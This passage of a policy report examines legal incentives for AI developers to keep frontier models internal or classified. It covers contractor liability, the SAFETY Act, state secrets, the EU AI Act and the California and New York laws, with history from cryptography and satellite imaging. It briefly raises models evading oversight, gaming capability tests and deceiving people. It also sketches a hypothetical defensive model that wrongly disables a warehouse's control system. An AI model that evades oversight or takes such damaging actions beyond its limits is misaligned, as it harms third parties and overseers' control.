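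The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat Zone Are Not Preempted* concludes that the ruling also overrides the broad tests other appeals courts had used. Within days of the ruling, defence contractors were preparing to rethink their risks and prices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026). Military work therefore became legally riskier in the same year that eight states sued OpenAI over its public chatbot. This slightly weakens the case that lawsuits will push developers towards the government.

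Congress could reverse this by passing a law that expressly protects AI contractors. It has already passed one for contractors in atomic weapons testing, as the Supreme Court pointed out.

### Indemnity and the SAFETY Act

With an indemnity, the victim can still sue and win, but the government pays. Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, lets defence agencies agree to contract terms that ordinary procurement law would not allow, when this would help national defence. Its implementing rules let the head of an agency promise to cover losses from "unusually hazardous or nuclear" risks beyond what the contractor's insurance pays. The promise does not cover wilful misconduct or bad faith by the contractor's senior managers. In 1998 the Army used this power to protect the manufacturer of its anthrax vaccine.

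This indemnity suits a general-purpose model better than the contractor defence does, because the model need not follow government specifications. A classified version with dangerous hacking skills could plausibly qualify, but a model that summarises personnel files probably could not, because its risks are not unusually hazardous. The agency also has to agree to the indemnity, which covers only work under the contract, so a developer could not use it to pay for lawsuits over its public chatbot.

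Even a complete indemnity would not change the ranking in the earlier hacking example. It would remove $1.5 million in expected damages, raising the payoff from classified deployment to $10 million a year from $8.5 million, but restricted release would still yield $19 million. It also would not reduce the price of exclusivity, since the developer could have the indemnity whether or not it also sold to others.

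The SAFETY Act of 2002 protects sellers of anti-terrorism technology that the Department of Homeland Security has approved. Basic approval, called designation, caps the seller's liability at the amount of insurance the Department requires and rules out punitive damages. A higher level, certification, also creates a presumption that the contractor defence applies. A plaintiff can overcome that presumption only by proving fraud or wilful misconduct in the seller's application.

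A model sold specifically to detect attacks might qualify for protection under the SAFETY Act, but the developer of a general-purpose assistant would have trouble showing that it was an anti-terrorism technology. The protection also applies only if the Secretary of Homeland Security finds that an act of terrorism caused the harm, so it would not cover an ordinary model error. After the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas, the hotel company MGM argued that the Act protected it because its security contractor had certification. MGM settled for up to $800 million before any court ruled on that argument.

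Sellers can get SAFETY Act protection for products they sell to private customers such as sports stadiums, so the Act gives developers no reason to leave the open market.

### The state secrets privilege

In 1948 a B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret electronic equipment. The widows of three civilians on board sued the government and asked for the accident report, which the Air Force refused to release. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court held that the government can withhold evidence if there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would expose military secrets. The head of the department must personally consider the matter and make a formal claim. A judge then decides whether the claim is justified, sometimes without reading the document. If the judge accepts the claim, the evidence stays out no matter how much the plaintiff needs it. The widows settled,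 and when the report became public decades later, it described poor maintenance and gave no details of the secret equipment.

The privilege can also end a suit against a private company. After an Iraqi jet attacked the USS Stark in 1987, families of sailors killed in the attack sued the makers of the ship's Phalanx anti-missile gun, alleging that it was defective. In 1992 a federal appeals court dismissed the case because a trial would have risked revealing military secrets. The manufacturers did not have to prove that the government had approved the design.

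The privilege could cover any model, including one bought off the shelf, because it depends on the evidence rather than the product, so it is probably the most powerful of these protections for classified AI. But only the government can claim it, so a developer cannot count on it when signing a contract. The government often has reason to help, though. It supported Fluor in court even though the Army's investigators had blamed the company. A plaintiff's best way around the privilege may be to find the same fault in the public version of the model and prove the case without secret evidence.

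### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act is the main European law on AI. It distinguishes a general-purpose model from an AI system, which is a usable application built on a model. Several provisions affect whether it covers a model that the public cannot use:

| Provision | What it does |
|---|---|
| Article 2(1)(a) | Covers companies that put AI systems on the market or into service, but mentions general-purpose models only when a company puts them on the market |
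| Article 3(11) | Defines "putting into service" to include supplying a system for one's own use |
| Article 2(6) | Exempts systems and models whose sole purpose is scientific research and development |
| Article 2(8) | Exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service |
| Article 2(3) | Exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes |

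On its own, Article 2(1)(a) would leave out internal models. Recital 97, part of the Act's introductory text, partly fills this gap by counting a model as on the market if a company builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper think this would cover most internal models, because a company that gives a model tools and access to its infrastructure has usually built a system. They also think the research exemption should not cover a company that uses AI to speed up its commercial model development.

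This reading is uncertain. The same recital excludes models used for purely internal processes, provided those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But it adds that models posing "systemic risk", the most capable class, should always be subject to the relevant duties. Recitals guide judges but do not create binding rules, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* calls the Act's coverage of internal use "an open question".

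Even if the Act applies, regulators learn less about models used only internally. Under the accompanying code of practice, a developer must submit a detailed report on a model's abilities and test results when it puts the model on the market. For an internal model, regulators mainly receive a general description of the company's safety procedures and reports of serious incidents.

The Act's national security exemption is broad, but it covers only systems used "exclusively" for such purposes, so the Act still applies to a system sold to both armies and businesses. The exemption also mentions only systems, not general-purpose models, so a developer that already sells a model in Europe could not escape its duties by licensing the same model to a defence ministry. The Act would not apply at all to a model that an American company built solely for US agencies and never offered or used in Europe.

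The United Kingdom has no comparable law on frontier models, so developers there have fewer release duties to avoid in the first place.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's RAISE Act, which closely follows the Californian law, takes effect a year later. New York's governor signed the final version on March 27, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Both laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and place their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

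The text of SB 53, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. Before or when it does so, a developer must publish a report on the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that uses a model only internally does not have to publish this report, but a large one still has to:

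- explain in its published safety framework how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight;
- review its safeguards before using a model "extensively internally";
- send the state a confidential summary of any assessments of internal risk, normally every three months;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

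The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* imposes nearly the same duties but shortens the 15-day limit to 72 hours and requires large developers to register with the state. A company that keeps a model internal therefore avoids little more than a public report, much of which it would probably write anyway. Because the penalties are also low, these laws alone give a developer very little reason to withhold a model.

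Both laws treat national security work more leniently. Their definitions of catastrophic risk exclude risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". They also let developers remove information from published documents to protect national security, though developers must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can.

SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal agency. Because an agency is a third party, a developer that gave one a new model would have "deployed" it and would normally have to publish a report. A contract that forbade disclosure could remove that duty.

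The RAISE Act has no such clause. New York might also find support in Hencely, where the Supreme Court said that states can generally regulate federal contractors on the same terms as other companies unless Congress has said otherwise. But it seems unlikely that a state could force a company to publish classified information. Realistically, it could get at most a heavily redacted report, which might still reveal that the model exists.

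The state laws may not last. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A court or Congress could override those laws, though an executive order cannot repeal them. Public release would then carry a slightly lighter legal burden, and developers would have even less reason to avoid it.

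### Gaps in the rules for internal use

Kwon and Casper identify three weaknesses in how these laws handle internal deployment. The first is unclear scope. Neither state defines "extensive" internal use, for instance, so a company can call a model experimental long after its staff have come to rely on it. The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers to hand over code, training data and weights on request, but its ban on deploying a model without complying would apply only once the model left the company.

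The laws also rely on occasional assessments, even though internal models can change every day. A company might assess a model in January, then spend February training it on internal code and connecting it to new tools. By March the model could be much more capable. If the company treated each change as minor, it might not have to tell anyone until its next quarterly summary, which need not include the underlying test results.

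Finally, regulators depend on companies for information. They may have the power to demand details about an internal model, but they can't use it unless they know the model exists. New York's register will list the large developers that operate in the state but not the models they use internally. A developer with a classified contract may also be forbidden to volunteer that information.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, published in April 2026, tries to reduce the last two problems. It proposes that companies report every 90 days, or sooner if they significantly change how they use their internal models. Its priority questions cover the capability gaps and human review mentioned earlier, as well as a company's safeguards, the worrying behaviours it watches for and what it would do if it saw them. Companies would publish a summary and give the sensitive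 details to regulators or trusted evaluators.

Developers could reasonably object that such reports might reveal trade secrets or help attackers get around safeguards. News that one company had moved much of its computing power to internal research might also prompt its rivals to race. Confidential reporting would reduce these risks, but the public would then have to rely on officials to notice problems.

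A company could also understate its risks. The paper's answer is stronger outside checking. It cites a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided access to their most capable internal models. The companies gave this access voluntarily, and the proposal would not require it.

### One error in three settings

Suppose a model defending a computer network wrongly concludes that an attack is coming from another company's refrigerated warehouse. It disables the warehouse's control system, and medicines worth $20 million spoil. The warehouse owner's legal position differs between the cases below, even though the error and the damage are the same.

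| Who was using the model | Whom the warehouse could sue | Chance of recovering damages |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital that bought it as a public product | The developer and the hospital | Fair, if it can prove carelessness or a defect |
| The developer, on its own network | The developer | Fair, once it finds out what happened |
| An intelligence agency, on a classified system | The developer and the US government | Poor |

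If the hospital was using a public product, the warehouse could sue both companies for negligence. It could also bring a product liability claim if the court treated the model as a product. The hospital's contract with the developer might limit what the two owe each other, but the warehouse never signed it. Researchers and other customers could help by showing that the model had made similar mistakes before.

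If the developer was using the model itself, the negligence claim would be much the same. A product liability claim would be harder, since the developer had not sold anything. The warehouse might struggle to find out whose model had attacked it, but once it sued, the court could order the developer to hand over its logs. Internal deployment would give the developer little protection from the negligence claim.

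If an intelligence agency was using the model, the warehouse might never discover the cause. If it did, it could sue the government under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows many claims over negligence by federal employees. The government would probably reply that how it defends its networks is a policy judgement, for which it keeps its immunity. The contractor defence would probably not protect the developer if the agency had bought a standard model, but it might if officials had specified that the model should disable suspected attackers without asking a human. In either case, the government could claim the state secrets privilege and perhaps end the suit. If the warehouse still won and the contract included an indemnity, taxpayers might pay most of the damages.

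The new AI laws would hardly help in any of these cases. The loss is far below the $1 billion in property damage that California and New York use to define a catastrophic risk, so the developer probably would not have to report it. Only the state's attorney general can seek the main penalties under either law, and these would not compensate the warehouse. The EU's new product liability directive would not help either, because it allows individuals, but not companies, to claim compensation.

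### Tying duties to capability

Legislators could base a developer's duties on what a model can do, whether or not the developer releases it. Kwon and Casper suggest that a company might have to reassess a model when tests show that it can deceive people skilfully, act autonomously beyond set limits or help with dangerous biology. Other triggers could depend on how the company uses the model, such as giving it access to sensitive infrastructure or running it with fewer safeguards than the public version.

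Requiring the same safety assessment for internal models as for public ones would reduce the incentive to withhold models from public release, because developers could no longer avoid the assessment that way. California and New York already use training compute to decide which models their laws cover, so they could extend the public report to internal models without creating a new system. The change would not affect ordinary lawsuits by users, which a developer could still avoid by not releasing the model.

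Capability is harder to observe than release, however, because test results depend on who designs the test and how hard they try. A company could also train a model to get the result it wanted. Limits on the total computing power used to run a model would be easier to check, but a heavily used translation model might exceed them while a dangerous hacking model did not. Rules based on how a company uses a model would target the risk better, but regulators would have to trust the company's description and would probably need whistleblowers to detect violations.

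A duty that began as soon as a model passed a test could also hinder research, because researchers might have to stop and complete an assessment before studying the ability that worried them. A short exemption for safety testing could help, but a company might try to stretch it to cover months of ordinary use.

The most serious difficulty for the claim is that regulating internal models as strictly as public ones could make classified work relatively more attractive. If legislators kept the national security exemptions, a government contract would become the main remaining way to avoid the rules. Legislators could prevent this by requiring the assessment at the end of training, before the developer gives the model to anyone. But an agency that had paid for the model from the start might insist that the model's abilities were already classified, and a state regulator would have little power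 to challenge that.

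## Cryptography: secret discoveries and public rediscovery

Cryptography is the science of protecting messages with mathematics. Since the 1970s, university researchers have published their discoveries in the field while intelligence agencies have kept theirs secret, so historians can sometimes measure how long a secret lead lasted. The US government also used the law to restrict what researchers published and what companies sold, though it did so to protect intelligence gathering rather than to compensate injured people.

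### How public-key encryption works

Before public-key encryption, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a key, usually a secret number used to scramble and unscramble the text. An army could send the key by courier, but an online shop could not do that for every new customer. Public-key encryption gives each person two keys. Anyone can use the public key to scramble a message, but only the matching private key can unscramble it.

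RSA, the best-known method, relies on the fact that multiplying two prime numbers is easy while recovering them from the product is hard. A toy version works like this:

1. The recipient picks the primes 3 and 11 and publishes their product, 33, along with the number 3. These are the public key.
2. The recipient works out a private key, 7. It has to satisfy a condition that depends on the primes: 3 × 7 must leave a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20.
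3. To send the number 4, the sender calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31.
4. The recipient calculates 31⁷, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, the original message.

An eavesdropper who can factor 33 into 3 and 11 can work out the private key. The numbers used in practice often have more than 600 digits, which makes factoring them impractical with any publicly known method, but nobody has proved that factoring must be hard. In *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, Pimpale (2026) calls the mathematical assumptions behind public-key encryption "shaky". A clever idea could therefore weaken the encryption even without a faster computer, so agencies have an interest in keeping such ideas secret.

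### Britain got there first

James Ellis, an engineer at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, argued in a secret report in January 1970 that public-key encryption was possible, but he did not have a practical method. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician new to the agency, found one in November 1973 that was almost identical to RSA. In 1974 their colleague Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a line that others could tap. GCHQ seems to have made little use of these ideas at the time, partly because computers were slow.

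American academics soon made the same discoveries. In November 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published *New Directions in Cryptography*, which set out the general idea of public-key encryption and a key agreement method like Williamson's. In April 1977, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT circulated RSA, which is named after their initials. GCHQ kept its earlier work secret until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. By then American companies had built a business on public-key encryption, and MIT had held a US patent on RSA for 14 years.

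GCHQ stayed silent for almost 28 years, but its lead was much shorter. The lead depends on the disclosure lag, the time between a secret discovery and its independent discovery or publication in the open.

### The attack that IBM kept secret

A secret about how to break codes lasted much longer. In the early 1970s IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977 and banks came to use widely. DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds, using one shared key and small lookup tables called S-boxes.

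By 1974 IBM's designers had discovered what academics now call differential cryptanalysis. The attacker gets the target system to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, and studies how the encrypted versions differ. Some differences are slightly more common under some keys than others. One pair reveals very little about the key, but enough pairs can identify it.

IBM chose S-boxes that made the attack much harder. The NSA already knew about the attack and wanted it kept secret. In a 1994 article, IBM's Don Coppersmith explained that publishing the reasons for the design would have revealed the attack and reduced America's advantage over other countries. Meanwhile, outsiders suspected that the unexplained S-boxes hid a back door.

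Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis in 1990. Their best attack on the full DES, published later, needed about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) chosen messages, so it was not practical. But they could break the eight-round version of FEAL, a cipher that the Japanese telecoms company NTT had introduced in 1987, with only about 2,000. IBM had protected DES against differential cryptanalysis but kept the technique secret, so designers elsewhere built ciphers without knowing about the danger.

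The NSA strengthened DES, but according to the agency's own declassified history, it also tried to get IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Diffie and Hellman publicly objected to the short key before the standard took effect, but critics could not tell why the S-boxes were good.

| Discovery | Secret date | Open date | Disclosure lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General idea of public-key encryption | January 1970 (Ellis) | November 1976 (Diffie and Hellman) | 6 years 10 months |
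| Practical method using prime numbers | November 1973 (Cocks) | April 1977 (Rivest, Shamir and Adleman) | 3 years 5 months |
| Agreeing on a key over an open line | 1974 (Williamson) | November 1976 (Diffie and Hellman) | 2 to 3 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 at the latest (IBM and the NSA) | 1990 (Biham and Shamir) | At least 16 years |

The lags depend partly on what counts as discovery. Ralph Merkle, then a student at Berkeley, proposed a limited form of public-key encryption in a course project in autumn 1974 but did not publish it until 1978. If his proposal counts, the lag for the general idea falls to under five years.

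These four cases also exclude any discovery that is still secret, so they probably understate how long a lead can last. But few academics worked on cryptography in the early 1970s. A lead might be shorter today, when many more people, and now AI models, are looking for the same discoveries.

### Warning letters and voluntary review

As academic cryptography grew, officials tried several ways to slow it down. US export law treated encryption as a munition and covered technical information as well as machines. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee who said he was writing as a private citizen, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers to warn that authors might need a licence to present papers at an international conference. The NSA denied being behind the letter.

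It still led MIT to temporarily stop sending copies of the RSA paper to the thousands of people who had asked for one. At the conference, Hellman presented two students' work himself, because Stanford's lawyers thought it would be easier to defend a professor. But the papers came out and nobody went to prison. In 1978 the Justice Department advised the White House that it was unconstitutional to use the export rules to stop private researchers from publishing their ideas.

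That year the government also issued secrecy orders on two private inventions, by George Davida and Carl Nicolai, but withdrew both after protests. The NSA then looked for an arrangement that researchers might accept. In 1981, a study group organised by the American Council on Education recommended voluntary review, in which authors would send papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but the authors would make the final decision. Davida, who was in the group, dissented.

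Voluntary review was a fairly mild form of closed government channel, because officials saw some results early but the public usually saw them too. It also could not keep a paper secret when others were determined to publish it. In 1989 Xerox decided not to publish a paper by Merkle, then one of its researchers, after the NSA objected. Someone passed a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online.

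### Export limits and weaker products

Companies found the export rules harder to ignore because they needed foreign customers. From 1992 the government quickly approved mass-market software for export if its keys were 40 bits or shorter. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key has 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as many possibilities as a 40-bit key.

In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that could test about 90 billion DES keys a second. At that speed, trying every key would take:

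| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 9.3 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 10²⁰ years |

On average, an attacker finds the key halfway through the search. The machine took 56 hours to find a DES key in a public contest. Ordinary computers could already break the export versions. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez used idle machines to break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key by Netscape's web browser in eight days.

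Netscape had responded to the rules by making two versions of its browser, with 128-bit keys for Americans and 40-bit keys for most foreigners. As a compromise, Lotus used 64-bit keys in the international version of its Notes software but sent 24 of the bits with each message in a form that the NSA could read. The agency then had to search for only the remaining 40 bits, while anyone else had to search for all 64.

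Other companies moved work abroad. In 1999 RSA Data Security set up an Australian subsidiary to sell strong encryption developed outside the United States. Supporters of the encryption program PGP had already exported its source code legally by printing it in books and scanning them overseas.

Encryption companies under legal pressure mostly kept selling their best products, whereas the broader claim about AI is that developers will withhold theirs. The companies sold strong versions at home and weak ones abroad, or moved development to a country with looser rules. They also lobbied to change the law. None of these responses gave the US government exclusive use of strong encryption, although the Lotus compromise gave it privileged access to customers' messages.

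### How the restrictions ended

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him he would need a licence, and in 1995 he sued. A federal judge ruled that source code was speech and that the licensing system violated the First Amendment. An appeals panel agreed by two to one in May 1999, but the court then withdrew that ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case.

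The government changed the rules before they could do so. From January 2000, companies could export mass-market encryption with keys of any length to most countries after a one-time technical review. People could put open-source encryption code online if they notified the government. Bernstein's suit eventually ended without a final ruling on the new rules.

His case probably helped, but the government faced other pressures too. American software companies were losing sales to foreign competitors, online shopping needed good security, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation had shown that 56-bit keys were too short. Restrictions on software had become expensive to maintain and fairly easy to avoid. Restrictions on frontier models might last longer because very few organisations can train one, but that no longer helps once a developer publishes the weights.

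### Old export ciphers cause new harm

Many servers still supported the weak export ciphers long after 2000 so that they could communicate with old software. In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker who controlled part of the network, such as a café's Wi-Fi, could change a browser's request for strong encryption into a request for the export version. The server would then send a 512-bit RSA key, and a bug made many browsers accept it. The attacker could factor that key in several hours using about $100 of rented computing power. About 37 per cent of web servers with browser-trusted certificates were initially vulnerable.

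Two months later another team announced Logjam, a similar attack on Diffie and Hellman's key agreement method. Many servers used the same 512-bit prime number, and after about a week of calculations on it, the researchers could break individual connections in about a minute. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015), David Adrian and colleagues estimated that they could compromise connections to 7 per cent of the million most popular websites that offered encryption.

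American users were vulnerable too, even though the export versions were intended for foreigners. An AI developer that sold a deliberately weakened model in some markets could create a similar problem if other companies built the model's limitations into their own systems. The risk is greatest for defensive tools, because a model that could not recognise certain attacks would leave its users exposed to them.

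### A suspicious random number generator

Computers need unpredictable numbers to make keys. In June 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) approved a generator for such numbers called Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA had designed. It was slow, and nobody had explained where two of its constants came from.

The constants, P and Q, are points on an elliptic curve, a mathematical object whose points can be added together and multiplied by whole numbers. The generator keeps a secret number *s*. In simplified form, it uses *s*Q to produce its output and *s*P to produce its next secret number. Suppose the designer knows a number *e* for which P = *e*Q. Then:

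***e* × (*s*Q) = *s*P**

The generator drops 16 bits from each output, so an eavesdropper has to try at most 65,536 possibilities to reconstruct *s*Q. An eavesdropper who knows *e* can then multiply *s*Q by it to get the next secret number and predict all later output. Calculating *e* from P and Q is impractical.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft described this possible back door at a conference in August 2007, 14 months after NIST approved the standard. They could not show that anyone had *e*, and said they were not accusing the NSA of deliberately putting in a back door. The security company RSA, a successor to RSA Data Security, kept the generator as the default in one of its products. NIST did not advise people to stop using it until September 2013, after newspapers reported on documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden that pointed to a deliberate weakness.

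Someone other than the NSA could exploit the design. Juniper Networks used the generator in its firewalls, with a different value for Q. In 2012 intruders replaced that value with their own, which would have let them read some customers' encrypted traffic. Juniper did not announce the problem until December 2015.

Shumow and Ferguson found the danger using only the published specification, which they could not have examined if the generator had been classified. But they had no power to withdraw the generator, and their warning had little effect until leaked documents supported it. External evaluators can therefore find a flaw that an agency has reason to hide, yet be unable to remove it.

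### The discoveries of 2026

In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had independently found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies promptly told the US government, consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when", and restricted access to the findings. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

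They think the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, newer encryption methods that are meant to withstand quantum computers and rely on different mathematics.

VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the government and the leading AI companies had been talking privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause.

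VandeHei found it unclear whether all three companies had paused. However, anonymous sources in a Reuters story, carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), say that all three did so at the NSA's request, with Anthropic's work on hold since October and Google's nearly stopped since November. According to a New York Times report summarised in Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026), the NSA also wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated with the agency.

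The NSA made the discovery public on December 2, when it urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to move to post-quantum encryption faster. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agency also told them to remove several older encryption methods but did not say whether anyone had weakened those methods. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the next day that the discovery was new and valid. According to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026), the centre had learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels, and its chief technology officer referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA.

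Some companies also knew more than their customers. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare as saying that it had been briefed but could not share all the details. This government channel was closed but unusually leaky. GCHQ hid the existence of its discoveries for decades, whereas the public knew about these within months.

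### What the public could check

The partial disclosure caused confusion because neither the companies nor the government named the affected standards or explained how badly the discoveries weakened them. Rumours spread online that major encryption systems were completely broken and that banks had only days or weeks to prepare (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that even security experts struggled to judge how serious the problem was.

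Anthropic did make another discovery public that same week. On November 30, after showing the results to the government and a group of outside cryptographers, it published research on a theoretical quantum attack against lattice cryptography, the type of mathematics behind some post-quantum standards. Once the work was public, independent experts could explain that the attack was not practical. Anthropic says this research is unrelated to the secret weaknesses.

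The comparison is not entirely fair, because publishing a practical attack would be more dangerous than publishing a theoretical one. Secrecy may well have been the responsible choice, but it left the public relying on assurances from the companies that found the weaknesses and from agencies with mixed motives. The NSA protects American networks and also breaks into foreign ones, so it has reasons both to fix a weakness and to exploit it. Its warning suggests that it put protection first this time, but outsiders cannot tell whether it is exploiting the weaknesses in the meantime.

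### How long this secret might last

Nobody outside the closed channel can calculate a disclosure lag for the 2026 discoveries, because the companies have withheld the dates and nobody has publicly announced the same results. Two companies separately found weaknesses within a few months of each other, which suggests that the lag could be short, but they have not said whether they found the same ones.

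A source told Reuters that some estimates put Chinese AI models only 90 days behind American ones, and that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, about two-thirds of that lead. A rival would not necessarily make the discoveries 90 days later, because it would also have to look in the right place and spend enough on computing. However, every rival has now learned from the NSA's warning that there is something to find.

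Replacing vulnerable encryption will take much longer. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish updating their systems in the first half of 2027. US agencies must protect the keys of their most important systems by 2030, but have until 2035 to complete the transition. Britain wants its highest-priority systems ready by the end of 2030. Cocks's method was three years and five months ahead of open research, so a similar lead starting now would end in 2030, before many of these systems were safe.

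The companies argue that stopping research would not keep the secret for long, because other countries also have AI laboratories. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who contends in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that attempts to break cryptography make it stronger. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." He is probably right in the long run, but a lead of a year or two could still give defenders useful time.

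### Why liability does not explain it

The discoveries show that private companies can find something of great value to intelligence agencies, share it with the government first and let officials influence what the public learns. This makes the third link of the claim, from withholding to government, more plausible. But the government received a set of findings, and no one has reported that the NSA received exclusive use of the models that produced them.

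No one has reported that fear of lawsuits led the companies to withhold their methods. Victims of a practical attack could sue the company that published it, and the company's lawyers may have pointed this out. But the danger of the discoveries and the NSA's request for restraint explain the known events better. The companies are also adding safeguards to stop their internal models from helping to develop new attacks, and liability for public release would give them little reason to do that.

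Legal restrictions may soon matter more. Reuters reports that the NSA is considering requiring security clearances for sensitive AI work on cryptography, a first look at significant findings, and limits on what commercial users can do. It is unclear whether these would be binding rules or who would enforce them. The first look would resemble the voluntary review of 1981, but mandatory clearances would go much further. Some foreign cryptographers fear that the US government could classify their work and forbid them to see it.

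OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says the government is right to decide who sees such research and when. If the government made the proposals binding, an American company could no longer choose to do this work entirely in the open. A legal rule would then have moved a frontier capability at least partly into a closed government channel, and shielding AI companies from lawsuits would not reverse that.

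## Satellite imaging: from secret programmes to licensed companies

For more than 20 years after the first spy satellites, only governments had detailed pictures from space. Today a journalist can buy one for a few hundred dollars. Capability in this field moved out of classified programmes and onto the market, the opposite of what the claim predicts. The US government kept several ways to restrict what companies sell, but in 2026 it relied mostly on requests to the companies.

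### CORONA and its successors

In August 1960, after about a dozen failures, the CIA and the US Air Force recovered their first film from CORONA, a satellite programme that they passed off as scientific research. An aircraft caught the film capsule by its parachute over the Pacific. That one mission photographed more Soviet territory than all earlier U-2 spy plane flights combined. In June 1961, US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers for long-range missiles. By September, with more CORONA film to study, they had cut the estimate to between 10 and 25.

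CORONA ended in 1972, but its images stayed secret until President Clinton declassified them in February 1995. The US government did not acknowledge the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs its spy satellites, until 1992. HEXAGON, a later film satellite that flew until the mid-1980s, stayed classified until 2011. The KH-11 satellites, which have sent digital images to the ground since 1976, are still largely secret.

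In 2019, the US government still had much sharper satellite images than the public could buy. That August, President Trump tweeted a rare public image from a recent spy satellite, showing a failed Iranian rocket launch. Analysts estimated that each pixel covered about 10 centimetres of ground on a side, compared with about 30 for the best commercial images.

### How companies got permission

Foreign sellers had weakened the case for secrecy by the time Congress opened the market to American companies. France offered SPOT satellite images with 10-metre pixels from 1986, and Russia began selling images with 2-metre pixels in 1992.

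Under the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992, a private operator needs a licence from the Commerce Department, which delegated licensing to its weather and oceans agency, NOAA. The operator must protect national security and respect the international obligations of the United States. It must also offer any government the unprocessed data on that government's territory, on reasonable terms.

In March 1994 Clinton directed officials to look favourably on satellites that would only match what was available or planned on the world market. The first licence for 1-metre images followed within weeks. In September 1999 the company Space Imaging launched Ikonos, the first commercial satellite able to take them. CORONA's best cameras had produced roughly comparable pictures from 1967, about 30 years before the public could get them.

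### Limits on detail

Early licences limited how detailed an image a company could sell. The Commerce Department lowered the minimum pixel size from about 1 metre to 0.5 metres in 2000. In June 2014 it allowed DigitalGlobe to sell 0.25-metre images once the company's next satellite had been working for six months.

These figures are the length of one side of the square of ground that a pixel covers, so halving the length quadruples the number of pixels. Going from 1 metre to 0.25 metres gives (1 ÷ 0.25)² = 16 times as many pixels for the same area. For a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, the difference is roughly this:

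| Pixel size | Pixels per square metre | Pixels covering the car | What an analyst might tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 1 | 8 | Something the size of a vehicle is there |
| 0.5 metres | 4 | 32 | It is probably a car and not a lorry |
| 0.25 metres | 16 | 130 | Roughly what kind of car it is |

The 0.5-metre limit had an effect close to what the claim predicts, because it reserved a company's best images for the US government and buyers the government approved. GeoEye-1, launched in 2008, took pictures with 0.41-metre pixels, but everyone else could buy only a version blurred to 0.5 metres. However, the sharper version had only about 1.5 times as many pixels per square metre, the restriction lasted about six years, and the company kept selling to the public.

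### The power to halt collection

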